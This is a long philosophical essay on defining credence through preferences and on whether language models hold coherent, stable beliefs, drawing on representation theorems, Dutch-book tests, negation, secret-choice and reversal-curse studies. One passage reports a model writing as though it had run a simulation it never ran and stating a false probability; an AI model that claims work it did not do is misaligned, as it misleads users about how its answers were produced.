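Beth's numbers are all 0.4 times Ann's, so the two women rank the offers the same way. Both would pay up to 50 cents for the rain ticket, although Beth is fairly sure it will rain. At that price she has a 0.8 chance of gaining 50 cents worth little to her, and a 0.2 chance of losing 50 cents worth four times as much.

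This works for any credences and any options. Multiply the probability of each state by some positive number $k_s$, divide all the utilities in that state by the same $k_s$, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again:

$$P'(s) = \frac{k_s P(s)}{K}, \qquad u'(a,s) = \frac{u(a,s)}{k_s}, \qquad K = \sum_s k_s P(s)$$

The $k_s$ cancels in every term, so each option's new expected utility is the old one divided by $K$, and no preference changes. For Ann and Beth, $k$ is 4 for rain and 1 for dry. Multiplying Ann's probabilities (0.5, 0.5) by these values gives (2, 0.5), which sum to $K = 2.5$. Dividing by $K$ gives Beth's probabilities (0.8, 0.2).

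Observing more choices doesn't help tell Ann and Beth apart. Once it is raining, dividing all of Beth's utilities by 4 doesn't change what she picks. If the two women hear the same forecast and update correctly, the odds they give to rain change by the same factor, so Beth's odds stay four times as high as Ann's and their choices still match. Savage's constraints can't rule Beth out either, because Ann satisfies all of them and Beth has the same preferences. Karni and Schmeidler reach the same conclusion within Savage's own framework in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*. When utility may depend on events, the probabilities are no longer unique, and the paper uses an argument from economic theory to select one set.

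Defining utility as constant doesn't settle an agent's credences, because we would still have to decide what has the constant utility. Suppose that tomorrow a dollar will buy either 100 yen or 200 yen, and an agent is indifferent between getting a dollar in the first case and getting a dollar in the second. If dollars have constant utility, the agent's credences are 0.5 and 0.5. But the agent is therefore also indifferent between getting 100 yen in the first case and 200 yen in the second. If yen have constant utility, the agent must consider the first case twice as likely, with a credence of 2/3. The agent's choices are the same either way, so we can't use them to decide which currency has constant utility.

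All this makes it hard to find out which credence an agent has, but less hard to tell two credences apart. If Beth's credence rose from 0.8 to 0.9 and her values stayed the same, her price for the rain ticket would go from 50 cents to about 69. An observer who assumed she was like Ann would get both credences wrong but would still see that they were different. So 0.5 and 0.8 pass the criterion, which requires only that changing one credence for the other would change some choice. But if values can change along with beliefs, a change in either could be the reason a system bets differently after a change of wording.

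We could also ask Ann and Beth how likely rain is. If they are honest, they will give different answers, and we will learn something from those answers that we could not learn from any bet.

### Objections to defining credence by preference

Lyle Zynda (2000) objected that the theorems don't even show that credences are probabilities. If an agent satisfies Savage's constraints, we can replace each credence $p$ with $b = 9p + 1$, so that certainty is 10 and impossibility is 1. A credence of 0.7 in rain becomes 7.3 and one of 0.3 in a dry day becomes 3.7. These add up to 11, so they aren't probabilities. But an agent who subtracts 1 from each number before using it to weight the utilities will make all the same choices. The agent's choices therefore can't show whether it has $p$ and maximises expected utility or has $b$ and follows this other rule.

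The best reply is that $b$ and $p$ are two scales for one quantity, like Fahrenheit and Celsius. Two credences differ on one scale exactly when they differ on the other, and rain is likelier than a dry day on both, so Zynda's objection doesn't affect whether two beliefs are distinct. It is still serious for anyone who wants to *prove* that rational credences must be probabilities. Rescaling Ann into Beth is worse, because it makes rain four times as likely as a dry day when the two had been equally likely.

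Meacham and Weisberg object that an agent can be represented as having certain credences and utilities without actually having them. They point out that a bank machine can pass for a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. The theorem would still assign him his old credences, which he no longer has. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise sees nothing in the theorems that shows the constructed probabilities are the agent's degrees of belief.

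Meacham and Weisberg think every way of connecting the theorem to real credences fails. People reliably violate the theorem's constraints, so we can't claim empirically that their preferences fit the constraints and reveal their credences. For example, many people will drive across town to save ten dollars on a 50-dollar grocery bill, but not on a computer that costs over two thousand. Emotions can also interfere, as when someone flees from a cockroach that they know is harmless. The weaker claim that people come close to maximising expected utility doesn't help, because other psychological theories describe their behaviour more accurately. If we instead stipulate that "credence" means whatever the theorem assigns, then most people don't have credences, and the word no longer refers to what we wanted to study.

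Elliott replies that this test is too strict. Most of the rival theories keep credences and utilities and add something, such as an attitude to risk. Nearly all of them agree that the more strongly someone believes they will win a bet, the more they will value it. In Elliott's view this connection is essential to what credences are and how we measure them, but it needn't be all there is to them. Looking at unusual cases also helps. If the building caught fire, a human teller would leave and the bank machine would not, so describing the machine as a teller leads to a false prediction.

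Holmes is harder to deal with, because the natural reply relies on a premise that no representation theorem proves, namely that beliefs are distinguished only by their role. The reply is that if his new states never made him act like Moriarty, under any circumstances, they wouldn't be Moriarty's credences. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this and rightly say that it assumes the connection they are asking for.

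Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007) offer the counterexample of a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He believes that Mount Everest is on the other side of the valley, but "he is indifferent among all things", so he has no reason to take or refuse a bet on it. If such a monk is possible, they argue, credence cannot be defined in terms of preference.

Some people reply that nobody could be that indifferent. Elliott doesn't rely on this, because ordinary preferences can also fit several sets of credences. He instead asks what the monk *would* prefer if he had other desires. Imagine two monks, Zee with a credence of 0.55 in rain and Zed with one of 0.70. Neither wants anything, so they have the same preferences. But if both came to want money, and could choose between 60 cents for certain and a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, Zed would take the ticket and Zee the 60 cents.

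Elliott develops the idea with a transparent robot that has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Observers hold the belief compartment in one state, put the desire compartment through every possible state, and record the resulting patterns of preference. Different credences should give different collections of patterns, even if some patterns appear in both. This is a good reply to Eriksson and Hájek, and it fits the criterion, but Beth remains a problem. If the robot's desires could include utilities that vary with the weather, credences of 0.5 and 0.8 in rain would produce the same collection, because rescaling the utilities lets either credence produce any pattern the other can.

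### What an accepted bet shows about a language model

A language model may be more like the monk than like Ann. When economists measure people's beliefs, they usually pay for good answers and assume that people want the money. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) says that it is hard to justify assuming any specific utility for a language model, and difficult to give one a credible incentive. In the rain bet, the dollar is only mentioned in a prompt. If the model is indifferent between winning and losing, the numerator and denominator of the betting formula are both zero, and its choice is compatible with any credence.

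A model that doesn't care about money might still accept a bet on rain. It may agree to most things that people propose. Offering the opposite bet in a new conversation would test this, since a merely agreeable model would accept that too. Or it may work out what a sensible person who wanted a dollar would do, in which case it still has to use its own estimate of the chance of rain. Its bets can therefore be informative even if it has no interest in the money, as long as the payoffs in the prompt affect its choices in the way that utilities would.

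A version of Ramsey's coin can test this. Suppose a model accepts a bet on a fair coin only if it stands to win at least 2.5 times what it could lose. It is treating a lost dollar as 2.5 times as important as a gained one. If it accepts bets on rain once the possible gain is 1.25 times the possible loss, its odds on rain must be 2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 2 to 1, which is a credence of about 0.67. This model would refuse an even bet on rain, just like the one in the original example. But if its answers ignored the size of the payoffs or responded to it erratically, its bets would show very little about its credence in rain.

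The calculation assumes that the model weighs gains and losses in the same way for rain as for coins. Beth violates this assumption, and models may well do so too. Yamin and colleagues describe a medical agent that doesn't ask a patient follow-up questions. It might be overconfident about the diagnosis or reluctant to bother the patient, and a developer would need to know which in order to fix it. In their own tests, they assume no particular utility function, but they let the value of an action depend on the patient's true condition and not on the description the model reads. Without this restriction, some utility function could explain any behaviour without attributing beliefs to the model. They admit that nobody could observe the difference between beliefs about the patient's condition and preferences that track it through the description. They choose to count such preferences as beliefs,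 which seems a sensible convention.

### Evaluating models without knowing outcomes

Andrews proposes using representation theorems to evaluate language models. The method tests whether some set of credences and utilities could explain a model's answers, so it doesn't need the outcomes that are usually used to grade forecasters. The researcher invents a set of problems, gives them to the model, and computes a penalty that is zero if an explanation exists and grows as the answers get further from having one.

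Savage's theorem can't be used directly because it concerns preferences over infinitely many options, so Andrews relies on theorems for finite data. By de Finetti's theorem, stated probabilities are coherent if and only if they don't allow a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. If a model's answers pass this test, no further test of the same answers could show them to be incoherent. Spot checks, such as whether the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 100%, can't guarantee that.

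For preferences, Andrews uses a theorem by Sydney Afriat about shopping. Suppose apples cost 2 dollars and pears cost 1, and a model with 10 dollars buys four apples and two pears. Then the prices swap, and it buys two apples and four pears. Each time, the other basket would have cost only 8 dollars, so the first purchase implies that the model prefers the first basket, and the second implies the opposite. No utility function on which more fruit is better can explain both purchases. Andrews's penalty would be 0.2, because the model wastes a fifth of its budget.

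A theorem by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito provides a joint test of beliefs and preferences. Suppose a model can buy tickets that pay a dollar if it rains, at 60 cents each, and tickets that pay a dollar if it is dry, at 40 cents each. With 5.20 dollars to spend, it buys six rain tickets and four dry ones. Assume that an extra dollar is never worth more to someone who already has more. Buying more of the more expensive ticket then makes sense only if the model considers rain at least 1.5 times as likely as a dry day, which means a credence in rain of at least 0.6. In the next round, the prices swap and the model has 11.20 dollars. It buys ten rain tickets and twelve dry ones, which by the same reasoning requires a credence of at least 0.6 in a dry day.

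These purchases pass Afriat's test, but no single credence explains them if a dollar is worth the same whatever the weather. An agent who needed a few dollars for a taxi on a wet day, and had little use for more, could make both purchases with one credence, so they don't show that the model has two beliefs about rain. One version of Echenique and Saito's test allows a dollar's value to vary with the weather. As of August 2026, Andrews had found no published use of such joint tests on language models.

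Passing these tests doesn't show that a model's beliefs are reasonable. A model that was 99% sure of snow in Cairo every day in July could pass all of them. Andrews presents the penalties as an addition to other kinds of evaluation and training. Failing a test is also hard to interpret without knowing what role the model was answering in. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, since it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

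Andrews treats wording more strictly, recommending that the same problem be described in several ways and that any inconsistency between the answers count as a violation. A model that bet one way on "rain" and another way on "not dry" would therefore get a penalty. This is reasonable if the aim is to make models consistent, but it assumes that the two wordings ought to express one belief.

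## How AI statements break the rules of logic and probability

We can check whether a model's statements are consistent without assuming anything about the model's goals. Researchers ran many such checks in 2026 and found plenty of conflicts, but the number depends heavily on the model and on whether its earlier answers are in its context.

### Betting against stock forecasts

In September 2026, Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6, on forecasts of stock returns. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked about the next trading day. They divided each return by the standard deviation of those 60 returns to get a number $z$, and split the possible results into four ranges: below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or above. Any combination of ranges is an event, such as "$z$ is between −1 and 1". There are 16 events,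 or 14 without the impossible one and the certain one. They asked each question in a separate session, and repeated this for 100 pairings of a stock with a date in late 2025.

Their score for incoherence is again the largest profit that a bettor can be sure of, with stakes of at most one dollar in total:

$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{j}\ \sum_{i} b_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gave event $i$, and $b_i$ is the stake on that event, which is negative for a bet against it. $M_{ij}$ is 1 if event $i$ happens when the return lands in range $j$, and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the bettor's total gain or loss in range $j$. The minimum is the bettor's result in the worst range for a given set of bets, and the maximum is taken over all sets of bets to make that worst result as good as possible.

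In one especially incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 that $z$ was between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it was between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it was between −1 and 1. The two small ranges make up the big one, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. A ticket on a range pays one dollar if $z$ lands in it. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each small range, for 26.11 cents in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the big range for 27.22 cents. If $z$ lands between −1 and 1, the bettor collects 33.33 cents on one small range and pays out the same amount on the big one. Otherwise, no ticket pays. Either way, the bettor keeps 1.11 cents, a third of the 0.0334 gap.

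The prompt listed 60 past days, and all three of these probabilities are multiples of 1/60 (24/60, 23/60 and 49/60). The model probably counted the days in each range and got one of the counts wrong, since 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. That would be an arithmetic mistake, and it would be odd to call it a second belief about the stock.

The scores varied by a factor of about 100. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, averaged 0.0021, or a fifth of a cent per dollar. Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.1994, so on average at least one of its 14 answers would have to move by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate.

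Even GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt included an irrelevant note from the user. Some of these notes raised its incoherence score about tenfold. The largest increases came from "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and a remark that the user's gut put the probability at around 70%, but mentioning a morning coffee also had some effect. The gut feeling could do this by pulling every answer towards 70%. If it pulled each answer a tenth of the way, an event at 40% would rise to 43% and its opposite would rise from 60% to 61%, so the two would add up to 104%.

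Questions that link two stocks or two days also raised the score. Part of the increase is automatic, because a bettor can ignore extra questions and so never does worse with more of them. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets that each had eight questions. In the linked sets, four of the questions split one event into parts, such as stock A falling sharply while stock B does each of four things. In the other sets, the four questions concerned parts of different events. Linking raised the score by 0.001 for two stocks and by 0.002 for two days, which is sizeable next to the baseline of 0.0021. However, the linked sets contain one more equation for the model to break.

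Randomness explains little of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave identical answers in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging the runs helped only slightly. Asking all 14 questions in one prompt brought the score almost to zero. Giving the model the number of past days in each range also helped, but telling it to count them itself made the score worse, as expected if miscounting is part of the problem.

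### One conversation or several

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, directly compared separate conversations with a single one. They used questions about future events to test three rules, with ten scenarios for each. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, a broader event should be at least as likely as a narrower one it contains, and two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

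When each question had its own conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a non-Democrat a 55% chance. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. When all the questions came in one conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro broke the rules in 10% of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B in only one of 30. The older Qwen-2.5-32B also did much better.

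The rates across conversations are high partly because Filbry and colleagues counted any discrepancy, however small. One of their pairs of descriptions is also doubtful. They asked whether courts would "block" restrictions on postal ballots and whether they would "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so Qwen's answers of 70% and 60% could both be right. Nothing similar explains the Donbass figures.

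They conclude that the models have learned the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across conversations. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because, as with the rain questions, a model that has its earlier answer in context may simply match it. Agreement within one conversation, or among the 14 stock questions in one prompt, is therefore weak evidence of a single belief.

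Statements can also conflict over time. Bayes' rule updates probabilities on new evidence by multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. Filbry and colleagues asked models to identify invented proteins and gave them all the formulas they needed. In one case, Gemma-4-31B gave the leading candidate a probability of 0.643 when answering immediately. After reasoning step by step, it gave the correct probability, 0.967.

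A harder version required a computer simulation. Gemini-2.5-Pro couldn't run code, but it wrote as though it had run the simulation and gave one protein a probability of 0.847. The correct figure was 0.261, and the model got 0.266 once it could run Python. The 0.847 is plausibly a stated probability with no belief behind it, since the model never ran the simulation it claimed to have run. But if the model then chose its next experiment based on that number, we would have some reason to say that it believed the number.

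### Statements and their negations

Negation gives a simple test because a question and its negation can differ by a single word. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, gave models short texts to which exactly one of three labels applied. For each label, they asked whether it was right, whether it was *not* right, and whether one of the other two was right. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

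The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 100% by 6.4 points on average. For Qwen, the difference was 29.3 points when the researchers used token probabilities and 12.2 points when the model wrote its probabilities out. Qwen's token probabilities for "yes" were usually too low, so the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its written probabilities were slightly too high on average. The pattern of mistakes in the beliefs someone attributes to Qwen therefore depends on which method they use.

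Qwen's token probabilities were also too low when the question named the other two labels instead of using "not", so that word wasn't the main source of its errors. Jev's errors were about five times as large as its variation between repeated requests would produce, so random variation doesn't explain them. But Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-5 passed this test, with its probabilities for a statement and its negation adding up to almost exactly 100%.

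That result also helps in judging the argument in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (Asher and Bhar, 2024) that language models can't avoid such errors. A language model spreads its probability over strings of words. If "It will rain" and "It will not rain" have probabilities of 2% and 1% as the next sentence, the other 97% goes to other sentences, so the two can't add up to 100%. The paper adds that a distribution over strings can't give every logical truth a probability of 1, because different strings have to share the total. The mathematics is right, but it concerns how likely the model is to write a sentence. A model that writes "70%" when asked about rain and "30%" when asked about no rain has given coherent answers, however unlikely either was as text. So the argument is a good reason not to treat the probability of a sentence as a credence, but it doesn't show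 that a model's beliefs must be incoherent.

### Secret choices and neighbouring facts

A set of answers can be consistent without coming from one stable state. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model secretly picked one of ten numbers or things and then answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers copied the conversation so far and asked the copy what the model had picked, so that the question stayed out of the main game's context.

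The chosen number changed at least once in nearly every game. GPT-4o changed its number on 43% of turns but never contradicted itself in its answers. DeepSeek-v3.1 changed its number on 38% of turns and contradicted itself in most games. Luo and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, so random sampling explains little of this. The number stayed the same only when the context window included it.

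These models are now old, but the experiment's design is still useful. If a model switches its secret choice from a polar bear to a panda, and every answer so far is true of both, nobody reading the conversation could tell. One could say that the model's belief about its choice keeps changing. It is simpler to say that the model never picked anything, so it had no belief about a secret choice, and it just names something that fits the answers whenever someone asks.

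Repeating one question can mislead in a similar way. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other agents agreeing on a wrong answer, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. To predict which answers would stay correct, Xu and colleagues also asked the model about neighbouring facts. For a question about who was vice-president of a mathematical union, these might be facts about the rest of that person's career. Their score multiplies the share of correct answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the neighbouring questions. If a model always gets the main question right and gets three neighbouring questions right 90%, 90% and 40% of the time, the score is $1 \times (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.4)^{1/3} \approx 0.69$.

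Answers with high scores held up better in all four models tested. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, misleading claims from other agents cut accuracy by 11 points for the highest-scoring third or so of questions and by 23 points for the lowest. So two answers can be equally reliable under plain questioning but differ in how easily others' claims overturn them. Xu and colleagues take a high score as a sign of a structured belief and a low one as a sign of an isolated, memorised fact. But a model may have been trained on more text about some subjects than others, which would improve both its answers to neighbouring questions and its resistance to misleading claims. It is also sometimes reasonable to change an answer because everyone else disagrees.

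### The reversal curse

The best-known logical failure of language models is the *reversal curse*. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. When the facts put the name first, the model gave the right description half the time if prompted with the name. If prompted with the description, it almost never gave the right name, which was no more probable than a random one. Training on facts with the description first produced the same failure in the other direction. But models could easily reverse a fact stated in their context window.

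The pattern was similar for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when asked for that parent's child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when asked about her. Nobody outside OpenAI knew what text GPT-4 was trained on, so Berglund and colleagues treated this result as tentative.

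By early 2026, the gap was much smaller in leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored each fact by testing whether it could complete the passage leading up to it. For stored facts, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning before answering improved its accuracy in both directions and narrowed the gap from nine points to two.

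Reverse questions were also no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from a list. A model might fail to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club and still pick out Oasis from four names. If writing an answer counts as behaviour, the model has two beliefs about Oasis, because it can answer in one direction but not the other. If only choices between given options count, these may be one belief that is easier to express in one direction. Calderon and colleagues favour something like the second view, since they regard the curse as a failure of recall rather than missing knowledge.

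Small models still show the reversal curse when they learn new facts. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, trained four models of up to 4 billion parameters on the relations among about 500 people with made-up names. The models almost never worked out who came before whom from sentences about who came after whom. Replacing sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" with ones like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera" raised success on such reversals to 45%, but the models could not identify a child from the parent with either wording. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, reached 50% on reversals by changing the training data in a different way.

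*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) warns that reversing a statement by swapping its two names doesn't always give a statement that follows from the original. If Bram is Dana's parent, "Who is Bram's child?" may have several correct answers, so a model that names another of Bram's children hasn't made a mistake.

A model that answers questions about a fact correctly in both directions may still have learned two separate things. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, trained models to fill in hidden parts of sentences. This raised Gemma-3 4B's accuracy on reversed questions about invented celebrities from near zero to 45%, but accuracy was zero when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asks for. The model's internal activity for a fact also stayed far from its activity for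 the same fact in reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately.

Behavioural evidence supports this too. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a problem with *model editing*, which means changing a model's weights to alter one fact. An edit can change the answer to a question without changing the answer to its reverse. A model could then say that Oasis first played somewhere else, but still name Oasis when asked who first played at the Boardwalk. This comes close to meeting the criterion for distinct beliefs, because one state has changed without the other and the model's answers show the difference.

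### Noise, wording or two beliefs

Forecasts are harder to interpret than stored facts. In separate conversations, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 3% chance of "at least 1,000 deaths" in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027, and a 10% chance that the death toll would "reach four figures", which is the same event. The difference could come from noise, from two beliefs, or from one belief and a sensitivity to wording.

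Repetition can deal with noise. If the first question kept producing 3% and the second kept producing 10%, as GPT-OSS-120B's stable answers suggest might happen, random variation would not be the explanation. The other two possibilities are much harder to separate. Suppose the model has one credence $c$, and each wording $w$ shifts the report by some amount $d_w$:

$$r_w = c + d_w$$

Reports of 3% and 10% could come from a single credence of 5% that the two wordings shift by −2 and +5 points, or from two credences of 3% and 10% with no shifts. A third wording doesn't help, because it adds another unknown shift along with another answer. To tell the two explanations apart, we have to assume something about the shifts, for example that they are small or average out to zero. Smolin and Wilder's single hidden number rests on such an assumption. It may well be true of the models they tested, but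 the answers alone don't establish it. The phrase "four figures" also doesn't push every model's answer in the same direction, since Gemma-4-31B gave the two questions 20% and 10%.

We could tell the model about a ceasefire and see whether both answers fall. If they do, either a single belief or two beliefs that respond to the same news could explain it. It would be more informative if only one answer fell, but a single belief could explain even that if the effect of the wording depended on the news.

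The two figures also came from separate sessions, so they may belong to two instances and not to one believer. Andrews and Sarkar say that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to what it believes. To find out whether the difference between 3% and 10% affects more than the model's stated estimate, we would have to see how it uses each figure. For example, we could ask it to plan how much medical aid to store near the border, using one phrase in some conversations and the other in the rest. If it ordered the same amount every time, the difference might affect only the number it writes.

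## Beliefs that no choice can separate

If a model orders the same amount of medical aid for "at least 1,000 deaths" as for a death toll that will "reach four figures", it treats the two phrases as one claim when it plans. Stalnaker's theory implies that a model that acts on its beliefs must do this, because the phrases describe the same possibilities. The theory implies the same for any two claims that are true in exactly the same possible worlds, however different they look, and some of the results are hard to believe.

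Take the three-digit security code on a bank card. "The code is 107" and "The code is the 28th prime number" are true in the same worlds, because 107 is the 28th prime in all of them. Most people would say that someone can believe the first without believing the second. The argument that nobody can goes like this:

1. An option assigns a utility to each possible world.
2. Someone who believes a proposition favours options that do better in the worlds where it is true.
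3. Necessarily equivalent propositions are true in exactly the same worlds.
4. So believing one of them disposes an agent to make the same choices as believing the other.
5. By the criterion, beliefs that lead to the same choices in every possible situation are one belief.

The first premise is Hoek's definition of an option as a function $a$ that gives the option's utility $a(w)$ in each world $w$. The function doesn't record how anyone described the option. If an agent cares about the description for its own sake, like an actor who gets paid for saying a particular line, the function already includes this, because the worlds where the actor says the line have different utilities from the worlds where the actor doesn't.

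For the second premise, Hoek uses dominance. Option $a$ dominates option $b$ given $p$ if $a(w) > b(w)$ in every world $w$ where $p$ is true. Believing $p$ is then a disposition never to choose an option that another available option dominates given $p$. This is rather strict, since few real choices are so clear. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, imagine a bank teller who asks a customer for the code. In some worlds the teller is a thief, and the customer would do better to give a false number even though the code is 107. Degrees of belief solve this problem. An agent's credence in a proposition is the total probability of the worlds where it is true, so equivalent propositions get the same credence, and an agent who maximises expected utility can't treat them differently.

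Stalnaker had a second reason for thinking that equivalent beliefs are identical. As Stanley explains, Stalnaker thought of a belief as partly an *indicator*, a state that under good conditions we are in only if a certain thing is true. Tree rings, for example, indicate a tree's age. A state that indicates that the code is 107 also indicates that it is the 28th prime, because the code can't be one without being the other. Stalnaker had an argument for his account of content, but he knew that particular cases seemed to show it was wrong, and he admitted that "the proper response is not so clear".

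The view looks least plausible for mathematical beliefs. A necessary truth holds in every possible world, so an option that does worse than another given that truth does worse in every possible world. So on this view, believing that 107 is prime amounts to avoiding options that are certain to be worse than an alternative, and so does believing any other theorem. As Stanley notes, we would then all know the whole of mathematics, since we all know that 0 = 0.

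### Why finer beliefs don't change the choices

The two beliefs about the code could be different states in the believer's head, whatever happens outside it. For instance, a system could store them as two separate sentences. Hoek argues that this makes no practical difference as long as we keep the usual link between belief and action.

Suppose that $p$ entails $q$, so that $q$ is true in every world where $p$ is true. If $a$ beats $b$ in all the $q$ worlds, it also beats $b$ in all the $p$ worlds. An agent who acts on $p$ will therefore avoid everything that a belief in $q$ would lead it to avoid, whether or not we say that it also believes $q$. Mandy, the criminology student, guessed 150 murders for Michigan while knowing that Detroit had more than 200. Because 150 is a bad guess in every world where Detroit had more than 200 murders, her belief about Detroit is enough by itself to predict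 that she won't make that guess. We therefore can't explain the guess by saying that she believed the fact about Detroit and simply lacked the belief about Michigan.

It doesn't help to split the information into pieces either. Suppose a delivery robot believes that the bakery is closed and also believes that the butcher is closed, but doesn't act on the two together. It drives to the high street, which costs it 1 if both shops are closed and gains it 3 if either is open. Staying at the depot is worth 0. We now offer the robot a side bet that pays 0.5 if the bakery is closed and costs 4 if it is open. A robot that acts on its belief about the bakery has to take the bet. But look at the total in the worlds where the butcher is closed:

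| | Bakery closed | Bakery open |
|---|---|---|
| Drive and take the bet | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Stay and refuse the bet | 0 | 0 |

Driving and betting is worse in both columns, so a robot that acts on its belief about the butcher must not do it. Once it has set off, it can't act on both beliefs. Hoek proves that an agent who reliably acts on each of two beliefs, in combined choices as well as single ones, must also act on their conjunction.

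Real people don't behave like this. If they did, they could solve a Rubik's cube on sight. Hoek points out that dropping logical closure from a theory lets us say that a person working on the cube gains new beliefs, but doesn't explain why the person can now do something new. He concludes that the link between belief and action has to change. The two beliefs about the code may well have finer contents that distinguish them, but an agent that obeys the usual link will never show that difference in its choices.

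### A bet on 107 and a bet on a prime

Kipper and colleagues describe a character, Chip, who believes that his card's code is 107 but doesn't believe that it is prime. Suppose an AI system is in a similar state and we offer it two one-dollar bets at even odds. It accepts the bet that the code is 107 and refuses the bet that the code is prime.

| | Code is 107 | Code is another prime | Code is not prime |
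|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on 107 | +$1 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet on a prime | +$1 | +$1 | −$1 |
| No bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second bet pays whenever the first one does, and in some other cases too. Suppose the system has a credence of 0.9 that the code is 107 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 899 numbers from 100 to 999, of which 142 are prime. Its credence that the code is prime should then be about 0.916. On average, the bet on 107 is worth 80 cents to it, and the bet on a prime, which it refused, is worth 83 cents.

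We can't explain this by giving the system unusual values, as we could with Ann and Beth, who made the same choices despite different credences in rain. Even if the value of a dollar varied from world to world, the bet on a prime would be at least as good as the bet on 107 in every world. For values to explain this, the system would have to dislike winning in worlds where the code is, say, 101.

So, as with the bets on rain and against a dry day, the refusal separates two beliefs only if we count bets with different wording as different bets. If we distinguish bets by their payoffs instead, the system has made a mistake. This is even clearer if we replace the second bet with one that the code is the 28th prime. The two bets then have the same payoff in every possible world, so a system that accepts one and refuses the other has accepted and refused the same option.

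Wording can matter for one innocent reason. A stranger who suddenly wants to bet about prime numbers may know something the system doesn't, so a sensible system might refuse. But the stranger's motives are an ordinary fact about the world, and a researcher could rule out their influence by telling the system that a coin toss decides which bet it gets.

Mahtani (2015), in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, gives a reason to take wording seriously even when money is at stake. She holds that a set of bets shows an agent to be incoherent only if the bets lose under every interpretation of the claims involved. Suppose the system pays 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the code is 107, and sells for 60 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if the code is prime. It loses at least 30 cents whatever the code is. But if "prime" had meant "even" and the code were 107, the system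 would have collected a dollar on the first ticket and owed nothing on the second, for a profit of 70 cents, so by Mahtani's test these bets don't show that it is incoherent.

The same test would also excuse the model that put rain at 70% and a dry day at 45%, because both tickets could pay if "dry" meant "cold". The model would fail only if we had spelled out "dry" as "not rainy". That seems too lenient. *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2021) objects that Mahtani's account fails to support some highly plausible requirements of rational coherence. Someone who bets heavily that a ball is scarlet, and almost as heavily that it isn't red, is surely confused, even though "red" could have meant something else.

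### Doubts about words

Stalnaker replies to the apparent counterexamples by saying that the believer is unsure about words. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, gives the example of someone walking around in a T-shirt who says they don't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. They are quite sure that it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but they don't know how the Fahrenheit scale works.

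This person does have two different beliefs, but only one is about the weather, and the other is about a convention. In some possible worlds, people use "50 degrees Fahrenheit" for a much higher temperature. A bet on the Fahrenheit sentence would lose in those worlds, if it pays according to what the words mean there. The two bets are then different options even when we distinguish them by their payoffs, and it makes sense to accept one and refuse the other.

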